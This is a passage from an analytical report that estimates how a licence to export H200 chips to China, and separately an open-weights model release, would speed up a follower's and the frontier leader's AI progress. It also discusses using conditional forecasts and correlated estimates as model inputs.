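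| Compute lost elsewhere per chip (q) | 0.1 to 1.7 | 0.41 | no effect | +0.3 to −0.5 |
| Compute outside China (W) | 50 million to 100 million | 71 million | no effect | +0.1 to +0.2 |
| Share of gain reaching the frontier (s) | 1% to 16% | 4% | no effect | −0.1 to +1.2 |

The range for u is wide because the evidence is mixed. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for research, but running finished models may take up to two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the world about 22 million. The ranges for D and W allow for a year of growth, and D is calculated on the assumption that 40% of China's compute goes into development.

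The top of the range for q is the 1.7 that the Institute for Progress calculated for new H200s that displace B200s. Displacing some other chips would make q higher, while exporting idle stock would put it near zero. The middle value of s comes from the earlier example, in which the follower's next model had a 4% chance of beating the leader's. For small gains, that chance is also the share of the follower's improvement that raises the expected best score. The range for s extends higher to allow for the leader learning from the follower's research.

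If the inputs are independent, the results are:

| | 5% chance of less than | Median | 5% chance of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's gain | 1.5 days | 8.5 days | 45 days |
| Change at the frontier | −0.7 days | +0.1 days | just over +2 days |

The follower probably gains a week or two from the licence. The licence hardly changes the pace of the frontier, and there is about a one-in-three chance that it slows the frontier down.

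For the follower, the share of chips delivered matters most, accounting for about 60% of the variance in the log of its gain. If all one million chips arrived, the median gain would be around 39 days. For the frontier, the most important inputs are the share of the gain that reaches it and the compute lost elsewhere. The share of chips delivered and the value of extra compute barely affect whether the licence speeds up or slows down the frontier, because they scale the gain and the loss almost equally. Better data on deliveries would therefore help estimate the size of the effect but not its direction.

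### What happens when the assumptions change

The second analyst in the example about Beijing expected 36% of the chips to arrive. Using that share instead of 20% raises the follower's gain from 8.5 to about 15 days.

The size of China's existing compute can matter even more. The IAPS forecast implied that, without the licences, China would have the equivalent of at most 356,000 H200s in 2026. That is only about half of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone, so IAPS may have counted only part of China's stock. If 40% of 356,000 H200s went into development, the follower would gain about three months. Estimates of how many chips China could make in 2026 also differ. The Institute for Progress puts a million H200s at about four times China's production that year, which would make that production equivalent to about 250,000 H200s. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, puts almost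 900,000 H200s at over twice Chinese production, so production could be as high as just under 450,000.

The model also spreads the lost chips evenly over buyers outside China. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that the leading American project will have 15 to 20% of the world's compute in 2026 and 2027. If a leader with 15% of the compute outside China bore the whole loss, its loss would be almost seven times as large as the model assumes. The chance that the licence speeds up the frontier would then fall from about two-thirds to one-sixth, though a close rival could take the lead and limit the damage.

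### A shorter model for an open release

For an open release, the first input is how much the frontier leader learns from the methods published with the weights. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so one day of algorithmic progress is equivalent to about 0.34% more compute. At 16 days per 10% more compute, that advances the frontier by a little over half a day. Suppose the release contains between half a day and 15 days of algorithmic progress that the leader didn't already have, with a middle value of 2.7 days. The frontier then gains 1.6 days, with a 90% range of about 0.25 to 10 days. This gain lasts until the leader would have found the methods itself.

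The second route is research that other people do with the released model. Suppose research on open models supplies 2 to 20% of the ideas behind frontier progress, the release increases this research by 1 to 15%, and an equally good open model appears one to nine months later. Under these assumptions, this route adds about 0.2 days, with a 90% range of 0.03 to 1.8 days.

Nobody has measured how much leaders learn from open releases, so the main input is little more than a guess. An analyst who thinks leaders already know nearly everything in the releases might use a range one-tenth as high, which would reduce the first gain to about four hours. The comparison with a chip licence is equally uncertain. Neither figure includes what followers gain from using the released weights.

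### Using forecasts as an input

Forecasters can supply some of the ranges where there is no data. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 AI experts and three highly skilled generalist forecasters to produce 75 questions about AI risk, arranged as simplified Bayesian networks. A panel could answer similar questions about a licence, such as whether Beijing will let in more than half of the chips.

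A conditional forecast directly estimates the probability of the final outcome if some event happens, but it doesn't isolate the event's effect. On Metaculus, 12 forecasters expected AI systems capable of developing AI software by July 2028 if the United States restricted compute before 2026, and by April 2027 if it didn't. The fifteen-month difference may not be the effect of a restriction, because whatever leads a government to restrict compute might also change the pace of AI. The condition also wasn't about export licences.

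Another pair of forecasts suggests that causation could run the other way. Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance of American limits on compute before 2050 if machines match human intelligence by 2040, and 15% if they don't. Suppose machines have a 50% chance of matching human intelligence by 2040, and limits have no effect on that chance. By Bayes' rule, the chance is then 67% in futures with limits and 45% in those without. Someone who read this difference as a causal effect would wrongly conclude that limiting compute speeds up AI progress.

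Dynomight (2022), in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, suggests making some decisions at random. A government could announce that it will settle one in twenty borderline licence applications by coin toss, and count only the forecasts for those cases. This would remove the link between the decision and its usual causes. It would also give forecasters more reason to be honest, because always choosing the option with the best forecast doesn't reliably reward truthful answers (*Securities Based Decision Markets*, 2021).

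Even an honest forecast can't be fully checked. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes conditions that can occur from counterfactual ones, which will never produce an outcome to compare with the forecast. Metaculus annulled the July 2028 forecast because the United States did not restrict compute before 2026.

### Models that share an assumption

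Epoch AI finds its estimate of smuggled chips fairly close to those from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk. But ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its ranges for the number of smugglers that year and for most of their sales volumes from CNAS. If CNAS overestimated how many chips a typical smuggler sells, all three estimates are probably too high.

The loss of information can be calculated. If k estimates each have variance v, and the errors of any two have correlation r, the variance of their average is

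v × (r + (1 − r)/k).

With three independent estimates, the average has 58% of the standard error of a single one. With a correlation of 0.8, it has 93%.

The three estimates of what 10% more compute is worth are also related. Two of them measure capability with Epoch AI's index, two share an author, and all three assume that the past relationship between compute and capability will continue. The estimates run from 11 to 22 days, so the illustration uses a wider range of 8 to 32. If their errors had a correlation of 0.8, adding a fourth estimate of the same kind would reduce the combined estimate's standard error only from 93% to 92% of a single estimate's. Adding an equally accurate estimate with unrelated errors would reduce it to 68%.
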